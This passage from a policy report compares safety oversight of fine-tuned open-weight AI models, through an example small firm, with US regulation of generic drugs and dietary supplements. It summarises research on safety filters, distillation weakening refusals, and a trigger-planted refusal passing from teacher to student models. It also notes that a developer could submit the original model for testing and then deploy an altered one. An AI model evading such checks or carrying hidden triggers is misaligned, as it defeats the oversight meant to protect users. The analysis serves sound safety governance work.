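Several filters are free to download. Han and Takahashi's models include two, DynaGuard and Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard, both fine-tuned copies of open-weight models. Nemotron Safety Guard comes from the same Llama model as Ashby's chatbot and is about the same size, so running it on every message would add noticeably to Ashby's computing bill. DynaGuard is less than a quarter as large.

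False alarms could be a bigger problem for Ashby than the cost of computing. Suppose that Ashby handles 20,000 messages a day, that 10 of them are harmful, and that a filter catches all 10 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The filter would then block about 200 innocent messages a day, including some from customers who already had complaints. Ashby could loosen the filter, which would let more harmful messages through, or have its ten employees read the flagged ones.

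A detector that reads the chatbot's internal activity would need almost no extra computing, because the chatbot produces that activity anyway. Cao and colleagues showed that a detector built for the original model keeps working on its copies. But their nearly perfect results came partly from testing on requests from the same collections used to build it. Neither of the two versions they tested would be good enough by itself. On harmful requests from other collections, the version that read the end of the request caught only 27% to 51% in the original models. The version that read the last step before the answer caught at least 97%, but it also flagged 47% to 83% of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous.

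François and colleagues add that developers control open tools completely and don't have to worry that a supplier will change something without warning. They also found large gaps, with few tests for languages other than English or for images and sound, and limited defences against prompt injection. They published this in 2025, and the tools have probably improved since. Free tools remove the cost of building a filter, which is the part a ten-person company could least afford, but the company still has to choose one, connect it, set its sensitivity and decide who reads the alerts.

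### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Ashby might also have a stronger model write the example answers. This is a form of distillation, in which a smaller model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). A company could reasonably hope that the student would learn the teacher's careful behaviour too.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, using models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Each student already had safety tuning, and its teacher was a larger safety-tuned model from the same family. The students trained on everyday instructions, learning partly from reference answers and partly by matching the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word.

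The students' refusals got weaker. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from 12.2% to 39.8% for the Llama student and from 17.7% to 30.8% for the Qwen student. The Gemma student changed less on HarmBench, but its rate on another test, SORRY-Bench, rose from 16.0% to 51.4%. When the researchers trained the same students on the same data without a teacher, the HarmBench rate was 22.5% for Llama and 31.9% for Qwen, so having a safe teacher made the result worse for Llama and made little difference for Qwen.

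The format of the training examples mattered more. Chat models normally receive text with special markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Leaving these markers out of the examples almost eliminated the loss for Qwen and reduced it for Llama, whose rate still rose to 29.8%. Students trained without the markers improved less at following instructions, so a firm that judged its chatbot only by how well it did its job would tend to include the markers, even though that format is more harmful.

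Some habits pass from teacher to student. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) studied an artificial refusal planted in the teacher, which appeared only when a particular trigger was present. Students that learned from the teacher's text inherited little of this refusal, but those that learned from its probabilities could inherit substantially more. A company that rents a closed model will often get only the text. François and colleagues noted, for example, that the service for GPT-4 didn't give developers the probability scores needed for some safety measurements.

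A planted refusal differs from safety tuning, but both show up only on certain requests. A teacher model that answers 5,000 questions about furniture may never refuse, which would leave the student no refusals to copy. Habits that affect many answers are more likely to carry over, whether good or bad. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that models distilled from a reasoning teacher gave toxic answers to harmless prompts about 20% of the time, close to the 18% for ordinary safety-tuned models. The distilled models expressed stereotypes more often (10.5% against 4.9%) but leaked less private information.

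Distillation can pass on refusals when developers design it to. *SafeSteer* (2026) adjusted a teacher model so that it refused nearly everything, including harmless instructions, and used it to train safer student models. It found no tendency to refuse too much when it tested the students on 805 harmless instructions. The result is encouraging for companies that set out to transfer safety, but a company that uses distillation only to get better answers about delivery times shouldn't expect safety to transfer too.

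### What model cards tell the next developer

Because adapted copies can differ so much from their originals, the next developer needs to know how a copy was changed. Model cards are the usual place to record this. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

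| What the developer provided | Number of models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields in the card | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

Model cards have clearly spread. Researchers at Google proposed them in 2019, and Hugging Face later built them into its website. Their content is much less consistent, and the 75.2% figure is probably too high. To measure safety content, Chae and colleagues searched for words associated with different risks. Their list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons included any word beginning with "capabilit", so a mention of a model's coding capabilities would have counted. Even real warnings were often vague, stating for example that the model "may generate harmful content" without explaining what the developer had tested or when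 the safeguards failed. Developers also rarely disclosed whether they had trained a model on another model's outputs, so later users cannot tell where its refusals came from.

The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related words the model cards contained. The developer's identity mattered more. Meta and Google used many such words, while Alibaba's Qwen team used few. The weak link with downloads suggests that users aren't pushing developers to document safety, since the most popular models would then have more about safety in their cards. However, all 500 models were already popular, so the comparison can't show how they differ from obscure ones.

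Using data from January 2026, Han and Takahashi collected 1,253 fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B from Hugging Face. A keyword filter kept the 521 whose model cards mentioned fine-tuning methods or safety. They then used an AI model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to answer four yes-or-no questions about each card. It classified 422 cards as describing the model's task, 436 the training method and 148 the training data. Only 60, about 5% of the original 1,253, were classified as describing any safety measures or intentions. For Llama-3.1-8B, Ashby's starting point, it was 324 out of 3,353, or about 10%.

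These counts are rough. The filter would have missed cards that used unexpected words or another language, and a small model makes mistakes as a judge. The figure of 60 may also be too high, because the question covered any safety-related intention, so a card announcing that its author had removed the refusals could have counted as a yes. But some developers may have tested a model and not written about it. Still, most of the cards that passed the filter described what the model was for and how its developer had trained it, so these developers were willing to write documentation but mostly left safety out.

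A safety note isn't strong evidence of safe behaviour either. Han and Takahashi compared the cards with their own test results and found that the notes were a poor guide to how a model would perform. A copied card can be especially misleading. If Ashby published its chatbot with Meta's original card attached, a reader would see test results from before Ashby changed the model.

### What licences require

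In principle, licence terms pass from one developer to the next. Meta licenses Llama on condition that users obey its acceptable use policy. Ashby accepts this condition when it takes the model, and is supposed to pass on the same terms to anyone it gives a modified copy, including companies Meta doesn't know about.

Chae and colleagues compared how the main open-weight licences restrict use. Meta's licence for Llama 4 includes a policy that forbids illegal, harmful and deceptive uses and failure to disclose certain information. A user who breaches it can lose permission to use the model. Google's terms for Gemma, its family of open-weight models, included a separate list of prohibited uses and let Google restrict users who ignored it. Responsible AI licences, or RAILs, write limits on use into the licence. The one for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, also restricts certain medical and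 legal uses. DeepSeek's own licence forbids military use.

Most popular models come with no such limits. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 models used permissive open-source licences, chiefly Apache 2.0 and MIT. Programmers wrote these licences to let anyone use, change and share software with as few conditions as possible. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, rejects any that rule out particular fields of use.

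It is difficult to add a use policy to a model already released under the Apache licence. The licence gives everyone broad rights to use and modify the work, without requiring them to accept the terms first, and lists all the conditions for passing it on. None of those conditions bans a particular use, such as military use. A developer that publishes a model under Apache and bans military use on its website is trying to withdraw part of the permission it gave in the licence. Chae and colleagues conclude that the licence will often override the ban.

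Alibaba has put itself in this position with Qwen. It has a usage policy but releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0, and in January 2026 neither the licences nor the model cards mentioned the policy. If Ashby had chosen Qwen instead of Llama, it might never have learned about the policy.

Even a company that obeyed every use policy could skip most of the leading labs' practices. The restrictions that Chae and colleagues compare mostly limit what people may do with a model. A rule against illegal uses doesn't require Ashby to check whether fine-tuning has weakened the refusals, install a filter or keep someone on call. Ashby could comply with a policy like Meta's in good faith and still run a chatbot that helps with half of all harmful requests.

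### Whether anyone can enforce the terms

A developer that has published a model's weights may never learn who broke its terms. Even if it finds out, proving that the user agreed to the terms can be hard. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a US appeals court refused to hold a shopper to terms that a website had merely linked to. Chae and colleagues expect similar trouble for use policies that developers post online without asking anyone to accept them. A developer that makes people accept the terms before downloading is in a stronger position. But if someone copies the model to another website, later users may never see the terms.

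Copyright would solve that problem if it applied, because, unlike a contract, it binds people who never agreed to it. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), another US appeals court held that a programmer could use copyright law against people who had ignored the conditions of an open-source licence. That case concerned code written by people. No court has settled whether copyright also covers a model's weights, but Chae and colleagues think courts are less likely to recognise it there, since copyright requires a human author and a computer produces the weights during training.

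Winning in court might not achieve much, because the user could be in another country or have no money, and ending a licence doesn't delete the user's copy of the model. Chae and colleagues give no example of a developer enforcing a use policy against someone who had downloaded its model, and the court cases they cite all involve ordinary software and websites. Licence terms may still influence companies that want to stay within the law, especially those with lawyers or with customers who ask about compliance, but they are least likely to influence the developers who cause the most concern.

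Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card and a revised Apache licence with a built-in use policy. The card would record which models a copy came from and what safety tuning it had received, and recommend new tests after any fine-tuning. The proposal addresses the right gap because it encourages safety work as well as forbidding misuse. It would also help a company like Ashby choose a starting model. But the card would be voluntary, and developers leave the existing safety sections blank.

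The more promising part of the proposal is for the websites that host models. They could make people acknowledge the safety information before downloading, display well-documented models more prominently, and hide or remove models that users repeatedly misuse. Meta can't easily find everyone who has adapted Llama, but many of those developers publish their copies on Hugging Face because they want other people to find them. Hugging Face could ask for a safety test before promoting a copy. This wouldn't affect Ashby, which has no reason to publish its chatbot and may never share the model outside the company.

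## Generic drugs: government approval and court limits on liability

Generic drugs are copies of brand-name medicines, usually sold after the patents expire. According to *Ensuring Quality and Access* (2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), they make up over 90% of the prescriptions that US pharmacies dispense. A company needs FDA approval to sell a generic drug, whereas Ashby can adapt Llama and put the result online the same day. The FDA holds generic drug makers to the same quality standards as the original companies. Small manufacturers can afford this because the law lets them rely on the original company's safety evidence if they show that their product is the same.

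### How a small firm gets approval

From 1962, US law required companies to prove in trials that a new drug was effective as well as safe. A firm copying one of these newer drugs generally had to produce its own evidence, even though the original company had already proved the same things. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 ended most of this duplication by letting the copying firm file an abbreviated application. It compensated the original companies by restoring some of the patent time they had lost while waiting for approval.

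The applicant must show that its product has the same active ingredient, strength, form and route into the body as the original. With few exceptions, the product must also carry the same label, including the warnings. Fillers and dyes may differ, so the applicant runs a bioequivalence study to check that these differences don't affect the dose a patient absorbs. The study compares how much of the drug reaches the blood from each product and how fast.

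*Pooled bioequivalence study database from Turkey* (Gurer, Çakmak Pehlivanli and Çakmak Demircigil, 2016) collected 261 bioequivalence studies, with groups of, for example, 24, 36 or 48 volunteers. Each healthy volunteer takes one version of the drug, waits until the body has cleared it, and then takes the other. Researchers use blood samples to measure the total exposure over time and the peak concentration for each version.

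Analysts then divide the generic's result by the original's and average the ratios across the volunteers. The 90% confidence interval, the range of average ratios reasonably consistent with the data, must lie entirely between 80% and 125% for both measurements. These limits are symmetric as ratios, because 80% becomes 125% when the original is divided by the generic instead.

Suppose that three firms test copies of a painkiller, and that blood levels in the same person vary by about 20% from one dose to the next. The results for total exposure might look like this:

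| Volunteers | Average exposure compared with the original | 90% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 95% | 86.1% to 104.8% | Pass |
| 24 | 88% | 79.8% to 97.1% | Fail |
| 48 | 88% | 82.2% to 94.2% | Pass |

A generic passes only if its study rules out a shortfall of more than 20%, which is stricter than the common reading that a generic may deliver 20% less of the drug than the original. The second copy delivers only 12% less but fails because its study cannot rule out a shortfall of more than 20%. The third copy has the same 12% shortfall but passes because a bigger study measured it more precisely. Real differences are usually smaller. When Barbara Davit and colleagues at the FDA reviewed 2,070 bioequivalence studies in 2009, the average difference in total exposure was about 3.6%.

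The study tests only the pills the firm made for it. *Prescription for Trouble* (Ball, 2025), testimony to a US Senate committee, distinguishes a drug's design from its manufacture. Two firms can start from equivalent designs, but one may employ trained staff and buy good ingredients while the other uses badly calibrated equipment and careless suppliers. The FDA therefore also requires firms to follow good manufacturing practice, a set of rules for running a drug factory, and sends inspectors to check that they do. Manufacturers must generally test each batch before releasing it.

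### Whether generics are as safe in use

*Generic versus brand-name drugs used in cardiovascular diseases* (Manzoli, Flacco and colleagues, 2015) combined 74 randomised trials of heart and blood-pressure drugs. Generics and originals performed almost identically on measures such as blood pressure and cholesterol. The difference was 0.01 on a standard scale where anything under 0.2 counts as very small, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.05 to 0.08. This is good evidence that the generics in the trials had their intended immediate effects.

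The evidence on serious harm is much thinner. Five of 2,134 people taking generics had a serious adverse event possibly related to the drug, compared with three of 2,136 taking originals. The odds of a serious event were 69% higher with generics (odds ratio 1.69, 95% interval 0.40 to 7.20), but the data are compatible with generics cutting the odds by 60% or multiplying them by seven. This interval is too wide to show whether generics are more dangerous or equally safe. A trial would need roughly 17,000 people in each group, about eight times as many as Manzoli and colleagues could assemble, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of risk from 1.4 to 2.8 per 1,000.

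About half of the trials were also short bioequivalence studies, some of them in young, healthy volunteers, and generic manufacturers funded 37 of the 74. A firm presumably takes more care over the pills it sends to a trial than over a batch it makes ten years later, when the price has collapsed.

*Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* (Noh, Gray and colleagues, 2025) compared generics on the US market that were made in the United States with those made in emerging economies, matching drugs by active ingredient, form and route into the body. The FDA treats the location of a drug's factory as confidential, so the researchers worked it out from a database of drug labels. The comparison covered 2,443 matched drugs, and India made 93% of the generics from emerging economies, according to the Kelley School of Business, where one of the researchers works. After accounting for sales volume and other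 factors, the researchers found that the Indian-made drugs had 54% more reports to the FDA of hospitalisation, disability, death and other serious outcomes than their American equivalents.

The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, which represents large Indian drug makers, replied that the FDA's database was unsuitable for judging quality. According to the Deccan Herald, it cited biases in who files reports, the lack of data on how many people took each drug, and the impossibility of proving that the drug caused the harm. The adjustment for sales volume partly answers the objection about missing usage data. Ball, a co-author of the study, answers the objection about bias by arguing that errors in the database should be random and so couldn't produce such a strong pattern. But the errors may not be random, because manufacturers pass on many of the reports they receive from patients and doctors,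 and some may do so more diligently than others.

The excess came from older drugs, which have lower profit margins and give firms more reason to cut costs. Poor manufacturing is therefore a plausible explanation, though the study can't establish it. The excess doesn't conflict with the heart-drug trials, because they compared generics with originals and their interval was wide enough to include a 54% increase.

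Laboratory tests avoid the problems of patient reports. *Pharmaceutical quality and cost-effectiveness of branded versus generic medicines* (Philips, Theruvath and colleagues, 2026) tested 131 samples bought from licensed outlets in the Indian state of Kerala, and all of them met the official standards for content, purity and dissolution. This shows that cheap Indian generics can be good, but the result may not hold for the rest of the country because the researchers chose outlets for convenience and left out unlicensed sellers.

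In *Poisoned Pills*, Clark-Joseph (2026) gave the US Senate a less reassuring picture. Valisure, the laboratory he co-founded, rated 359 suppliers of 25 drugs for a US military project and put 15% in the highest-risk category. Valisure sells drug testing, so it gains from such findings, and a high-risk rating isn't the same as failing a legal standard. But one of his examples is hard to dismiss. After many complaints about a generic version of tacrolimus, which stops the body rejecting a transplanted organ, the FDA took 11 years to complete a study that found the generic wasn't bioequivalent to the original.

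### Medicines made under weaker regulators

Good manufacturing depends partly on who enforces it. In *Relationship between Prices and Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Manufacturers*, Gabel, Martus and Heide (2024) analysed 711 samples of 18 common medicines bought in Cameroon, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Nigeria. They measured how much active ingredient each sample contained and, for most, how well it dissolved. Fourteen samples were fakes or had falsified expiry dates.

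Of the genuine samples, 626 were generics from countries without a regulator that international buyers class as stringent, and 132 of them (21.1%) were substandard. The other 71 were mostly original brands and generics from countries with stringent regulators, such as those in Europe and North America, and none were substandard.

| Country of manufacture | Substandard samples |
|---|---|
| Nigeria | 28.9% |
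| India | 23.3% |
| China | 15.3% |
| Kenya | 15.0% |

The ranking of countries is less certain than it appears in the table. India supplied about 320 of the 626 samples and China about 140, but all the African countries together supplied only a quarter, so the figure for Kenya in particular comes from few samples. The comparison group had only 71 samples, including three from Nigeria and 17 from the Congo, and the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant in either country. Even with no failures in 71 samples, the true failure rate could be around 4%.

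Some medicines may also have deteriorated in a hot storeroom after leaving the factory in good condition. Many of the better-regulated medicines came from private pharmacies in Cameroon, which may have stored them more carefully than a market stall would. Better regulation probably explains much of the gap between 21.1% and zero, but the study can't show how much.

Differences between companies were as large as those between countries. The World Health Organization inspects factories when a company seeks its approval for a product, and it had published inspection reports for 12 of the 158 manufacturers in the weakly regulated group. Six of the 82 samples from these 12 manufacturers were substandard (7.3%), compared with 23.2% for the other manufacturers, and their prices were about a third lower. Careful companies are more likely to invite inspectors, so the inspections may not have caused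 the better quality. The low prices do show that quality needn't make a medicine expensive. This is less reassuring for smaller manufacturers, because a large company can spread the cost of a good laboratory over far more pills.

### False data and rare inspections

Approval is reliable only if the data the regulator receives is reliable. In the late 1980s Mylan, a generic manufacturer, suspected FDA staff of favouring its competitors. It hired private investigators and took their findings to Congress. By 1989 the affair had become a national scandal, and several FDA employees pleaded guilty to taking payments from companies whose applications they handled.

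Some manufacturers had also cheated on the bioequivalence test itself. Vitarine Pharmaceuticals wanted to sell a copy of Dyazide, a brand-name blood-pressure drug, and submitted Dyazide for testing in place of its own product. A limit stricter than 80% to 125% would not have caught this, because the test compared Dyazide with itself. Congress responded in 1992 with a law that lets the FDA ban people and companies convicted of such offences from the approval process.

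Ranbaxy, once one of India's largest drug companies, repeated the fraud on a larger scale. Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive, exposed its practices (Counterview, 2025). He warned the FDA in 2005 that the company was inventing test results. The FDA blocked imports of more than 30 Ranbaxy drugs in 2008. In 2013 the company's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, including false statements to the FDA, and Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million in criminal and civil penalties. The FDA had approved Ranbaxy's products and had the power to inspect its factories, but it still needed a warning from an insider, and the guilty plea came eight years after that warning.

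The FDA still rarely inspects many foreign drug factories. In a medical journal article that Clark-Joseph attached to his testimony, Kevin Schulman and Arthur Kellermann cite a 2022 government finding that the FDA hadn't inspected 61% of foreign plants in the previous five years. They also describe a 2023 visit to Intas Pharmaceuticals in India, where inspectors reported that employees had poured acid over quality records so that no one could read them.

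Advance notice makes such concealment easier. American factories usually get little or none, while those in India and China have traditionally had weeks or months to prepare. Ball and his colleagues compared the results of an FDA trial of surprise inspections in India with those of earlier, announced inspections of the same plants. The odds of receiving the worst rating were about three and a half times as high when inspectors arrived unannounced. The size of the difference suggests that many plants had cleaned up before the announced inspections, although some may have deteriorated between the two visits. The FDA carried out more surprise inspections in both countries in fiscal year 2026 than in the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*.

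The agency can also find a serious problem but feel unable to stop sales because doing so could cause a shortage. Intas was one of only two US suppliers of cisplatin, a cancer drug, and its failed inspection led to a shortage that lasted months. Hwang (2025), in *Threat in Your Medicine Cabinet*, reported that over a dozen years the FDA had granted exemptions for drugs from at least 22 foreign factories that had violated critical standards, so that the drugs could keep reaching American patients.

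European regulators rely less than the FDA on what manufacturers show inspectors, because official European laboratories routinely test medicines taken from the market. The FDA has tested only occasional samples. In November 2026 it announced that it would buy and test more medicines from pharmacies and wholesalers, but it didn't say how many or how often (Roy, 2026, *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns*).

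### Lawsuits over warnings

Patients can usually sue a company that fails to warn them about a danger, but generic drug makers face much less risk of such suits because they must copy the original drug's label.

The Supreme Court first considered the liability of original manufacturers. Diana Levine, a musician from Vermont, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan and some of it entered an artery. She argued that the label should have warned more strongly against the method of injection. Wyeth replied that the FDA had approved the label. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the court ruled for Levine because FDA rules allowed Wyeth to strengthen a warning without waiting for permission. FDA approval set a minimum standard for the label, and the company remained responsible for its contents.

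Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the court reached the opposite result for generics. Gladys Mensing had developed a severe movement disorder after taking a generic version of the stomach drug Reglan for years. Like Levine, she argued that the warning was inadequate. But federal law required PLIVA, the manufacturer, to use the same label as Reglan, so it couldn't add the stronger warning that state law required on its own. Federal law prevails in such a conflict, and the court blocked her claim by five votes to four. The majority acknowledged that the difference from Levine's case would make little sense to a patient, who may get the generic only because a pharmacist substituted it.

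Karen Bartlett argued instead that a generic drug's design was unreasonably dangerous. The drug, a painkiller called sulindac, had caused a reaction that destroyed much of her skin and left her nearly blind. A jury agreed with her and awarded her $21 million, but the Supreme Court overturned the award in *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), again by five to four. Mutual couldn't change the drug's composition or its label. A lower court had reasoned that Mutual could obey both federal and state law by not selling the drug, but the majority said that a company didn't have to leave the market to avoid a conflict between the two.

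A patient can still generally sue over a contaminated batch, and some courts allow claims against a generic manufacturer that failed to copy an improved warning after the original company adopted it. But a generic manufacturer that sees a new danger in its own customers' reports and keeps quiet faces little risk of liability. In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic firms update their warnings themselves, which would probably have exposed them to lawsuits again, but it withdrew the proposal in 2018.

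Some patients have therefore sued the original manufacturer over a generic they took. They argue that the original company writes the warning and knows that every generic firm must copy it. California's highest court accepted this argument in *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017), even though Novartis had sold its rights to the drug years before the plaintiffs' mother took a generic version. Massachusetts allows such claims only if the original company was reckless. Most courts reject them, as West Virginia's did in 2018, because the original company neither made nor profited from the product that caused the harm. Alabama's highest court accepted the theory, but the state legislature overruled it in 2015. In much of the country, then, a patient harmed by an inadequate warning on a generic has nobody to sue.

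### What AI would need to copy this arrangement

An AI version of the abbreviated application for generic drugs would let a small developer rely on the original developer's safety tests. Those tests would have to be good enough to rely on, as clinical trials are for drugs, and even the leading labs lack human uplift trials. Most approval schemes for AI models are also still proposals.

The bigger obstacle is testing whether two models are the same. This is easy for exact copies, because software can compute a short fingerprint of each file and compare them. An application builder using an unaltered model could therefore rely on the supplier's evidence about the model, but that evidence would not cover the instructions and tools the builder had added. Ashby's fine-tuned model would fail this check. A generic manufacturer wants its drug to behave exactly like the original, but Ashby changed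 the model on purpose, so its test would have to allow a new writing style while catching a loss of safety.

Such a test could take the same form as the bioequivalence rule. A laboratory would put the same unpublished harmful requests to both models and measure how much more often the copy complied. The copy would pass if the whole confidence interval for that increase stayed below, say, five percentage points. Of the Llama copies that Cao and colleagues made, those trained on maths or medical questions would have passed, but those trained on general instructions or coding would have failed badly. Because safety varies between training runs, approval would have to cover only the specific file tested, and Ashby would need a new test each time it retrained.

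Passing would prove much less for an AI model than it does for a drug. Most swallowed medicines have to reach the blood to work, so two versions that produce the same blood levels should have much the same effects. Nobody has found an equivalent measurement for AI. A model's refusals on one set of requests don't show how it will respond to a new jailbreak or whether it will cheat as an agent, and Gray Swan's rankings changed from one hazard to the next. The abbreviated application helps small firms mainly because it is short. A regulator could require a separate comparison for every hazard, but each one would add to the cost and reduce that benefit.

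The regulator would also have to check what the developer sold afterwards. A firm could easily repeat Vitarine's trick with software by submitting the original model for testing and then giving customers the altered one. Recording the tested file's fingerprint would help only if inspectors could compare it with that of the file in use. Surprise tests would be easier than in the drug industry, because an inspector could test the model from another country through an ordinary customer account, as long as the firm couldn't recognise the account.

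Ashby couldn't easily use PLIVA's defence, because no general rule stops it from adding its own test results to Meta's model card. But if a law made adapters reproduce the original card word for word, courts might well excuse them from lawsuits over what it left out. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting adapters add warnings about their own versions.

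## Dietary supplements: manufacturing rules without approval before sale

In the United States, a company can sell a vitamin pill or herbal capsule without FDA approval, much as Ashby can put its chatbot online. More than half of American adults take such supplements. Manufacturers must follow rules on how they make their products, but nobody has to check the products before they go on sale.

### The 1994 Act

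The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 made supplements a category of food. Manufacturers are responsible for having evidence that their ingredients are safe, but they usually don't have to show it to the FDA. The FDA's *Backgrounder on the Final Rule for Current Good Manufacturing Practices* (2007) describes the agency's duty as acting against unsafe supplements once they are on the market.

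To have a supplement declared unsafe, the government must show that the supplement presents a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury when used as the label directs, but not that anyone has been hurt. The government has the burden of proof and must give the company at least 10 days' notice before going to court, according to the law firm Venable (1996). According to SupplySide Supplement Journal's *FD&C*, the burden is the same for ordinary food, and the government can stop sales at once in an emergency. The FDA therefore has real powers over supplements, but it knows much less about them when they go on sale than it does about generic drugs.

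Ingredients not on the US market before 15 October 1994 are a partial exception. A company must send the FDA evidence of a new ingredient's safety at least 75 days before selling it, unless the ingredient was already part of the food supply. Kerksick, Wilborn and colleagues (2018), in *ISSN exercise & sports nutrition review update*, acknowledge that companies have introduced many ingredients since 1994 without sending this evidence. Some companies have their own experts declare the ingredient safe and keep the file themselves, so the FDA sees the file only if it challenges the product.

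The market grew quickly under this arrangement, from about 4,000 products in 1994 to between 50,000 and more than 80,000 by 2019, according to the FDA's *Dietary Supplements* (2025), a manual for its inspectors. More than 10,000 facilities worldwide produce supplements.

### What the 2007 manufacturing rule requires

The 1994 Act also allowed the FDA to write manufacturing rules, but the agency didn't finish them until 2007. eCFR's *Requirement to Establish a Production and Process Control System*, the central part of the current rule, requires a manufacturer to first specify what each ingredient should be and what the finished product should contain, including its strength and the limits on contamination. Before using a dietary ingredient, the manufacturer must run at least one test to confirm its identity, for example that a sack labelled as turmeric contains turmeric. It must then test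 finished batches, or a statistically sound sample of them, and reject any that fail. It must also keep records and store samples from each lot in case of a later investigation.

A manufacturer may rely on a supplier's certificate for an ingredient's other properties, such as its purity, if it first confirms the supplier's results with its own tests and rechecks them periodically. Ashby could likewise spot-check Meta's published safety tests on the original Llama model and spend most of its effort on the version it had fine-tuned.

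The rule has a large gap because manufacturers write their own specifications. A company can comply fully and still sell a pill that contains exactly what the label lists but does nothing for the buyer. AI safety frameworks have the same weakness when developers choose their own danger thresholds.

Small firms got extra time to comply but no permanent exemption. The dates and costs below come from GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services, Food and Drug Administration* (2007), a review by the government's audit office that reported the FDA's own estimates.

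| Employees | Deadline | Estimated cost per establishment per year |
|---|---|---|
| 500 or more | June 2008 | Not given |
| 20 to 499 | June 2009 | $184,000 |
| Fewer than 20 | June 2010 | $46,000 |

On these averages, a firm with 10 employees would pay $4,600 per employee and one with 200 would pay $920. A 2003 draft of the rule would have cost more because it required far more testing of ingredients and finished batches. Many small firms told the FDA that the draft would put them out of business. The agency responded by allowing supplier certificates and sampling in its final rule, *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacturing, Packaging, Labeling, or Holding Operations* (2007). It still predicted that some firms would close or move abroad and that others would not comply.

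The FDA estimated that the rule would cost the industry about $190 million in its third year and bring measurable benefits of $44 million a year. It argued that the rule was still worthwhile because it would also bring benefits that could not be quantified, such as fewer chronic illnesses.

### What inspectors find

The prediction about compliance was right. Kerksick and colleagues report that 23.48% of the FDA's 656 inspections in fiscal 2017 led to citations for missing product specifications, and 18.47% led to citations for failures in quality-control procedures. Each figure covers one type of fault, so the share of facilities with any fault was higher. Burns, Perez-Sanchez and Katta (2020), in *Risks of Skin, Hair, and Nail Supplements*, put that share at 51% for fiscal 2019.

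The newest figures come from *FDA Finds Problems at 49% of Supplement Manufacturing Sites* (2026) by ConsumerLab.com, a company that tests supplements. ConsumerLab obtained the results of 800 inspections through a freedom of information request.

| Fiscal year | Cited, all inspected facilities | Cited, US facilities only |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Not reported | 61.5% |
| 2019 | 51% | Not reported |
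| 2020 | 51% | 52% |
| 2025 | 49.1% | 47.6% |

Facilities abroad did much worse in 2025. Inspectors cited 72.5% of the 80 they visited, including all 10 in India.

A citation records what an inspector saw on the day, and the company can reply before the FDA reaches a final decision. Some faults are minor. But the most common ones in 2020 were missing product specifications, missing quality-control procedures and incomplete batch records. These matter more than they may appear to, because a company that has never written down how strong its pills should be can't check whether a batch is the right strength. Burns and colleagues describe a manufacturing error that left supplements with 200 times the labelled amount of selenium and poisoned several people.

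Cara Welch, who directed the FDA's supplement office, said in 2025 that inspectors found the same ten leading violations year after year, though the rule had by then applied to even the smallest firms for 15 years. In NutraIngredients' *Is FDA exploring how to leverage third-party audit information for cGMP compliance?* (2025), Welch said that the agency usually did 500 to 600 inspections a year and was probably "about tapped out". Even the 800 inspections in fiscal 2025 covered less than 8% of the more than 10,000 facilities, a rate at which the average facility would be inspected once in over 12 years.

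Half of inspected facilities have faults, but the share among all facilities may differ because the FDA doesn't choose which ones to inspect at random. The agency's manual gives priority to firms that have had a serious recall or a bad previous inspection, have never been inspected, or make riskier products such as herbal extracts. These priorities probably raise the citation rate. But inspectors can't visit factories they don't know about, and sellers who hide from the FDA are unlikely to be careful. The mix of facilities also changes from year to year, which could explain part of the apparent improvement since 2015.

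### Supplements with hidden drugs

Some sellers put prescription drugs in their supplements so that customers will notice an effect. *Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients Included in Dietary Supplements* (Tucker, Fischer and colleagues, 2018) counted 776 adulterated products in FDA warnings from 2007 to 2016. Of these, 353 were sold for sexual enhancement, 317 for weight loss and 92 for muscle growth. In almost 98% of cases, the label didn't mention the drug.

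Most of the sexual enhancement products contained sildenafil, the drug in Viagra, or a close chemical relative. Sildenafil can lower blood pressure dangerously in people who take nitrates. Doctors tell these patients to avoid Viagra, so some may buy a "natural" alternative and get the same drug without the warning. Among the weight-loss products, 85% contained sibutramine, which left the US market in 2010 because of its heart risks.

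| Most serious public step recorded | Products |
|---|---|
| Recall by the company | 360 |
| Public notification | 342 |
| News release | 58 |
| Consumer update | 8 |
| Warning letter to the company | 7 |
| Justice Department press release | 1 |

The recalls were voluntary, and they became less common. In both 2015 and 2016, the FDA issued only a public notification for more than 80% of the products, which tells consumers to avoid a product but doesn't remove it from sale. One reason may be that the FDA often had no company to deal with. For 306 of the 443 products it reported between 2012 and 2016, the warnings identified no company.

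Some products stayed on the market after a warning. The FDA caught 28 of them two or three times, at least six months apart, and 19 of those contained a new drug when caught again. *Prevalence of adulteration in dietary supplements and recommendations for safe supplement practices* (Jagim, Harty and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier test of 27 recalled products still on sale in 2013, two-thirds of which still contained banned drugs.

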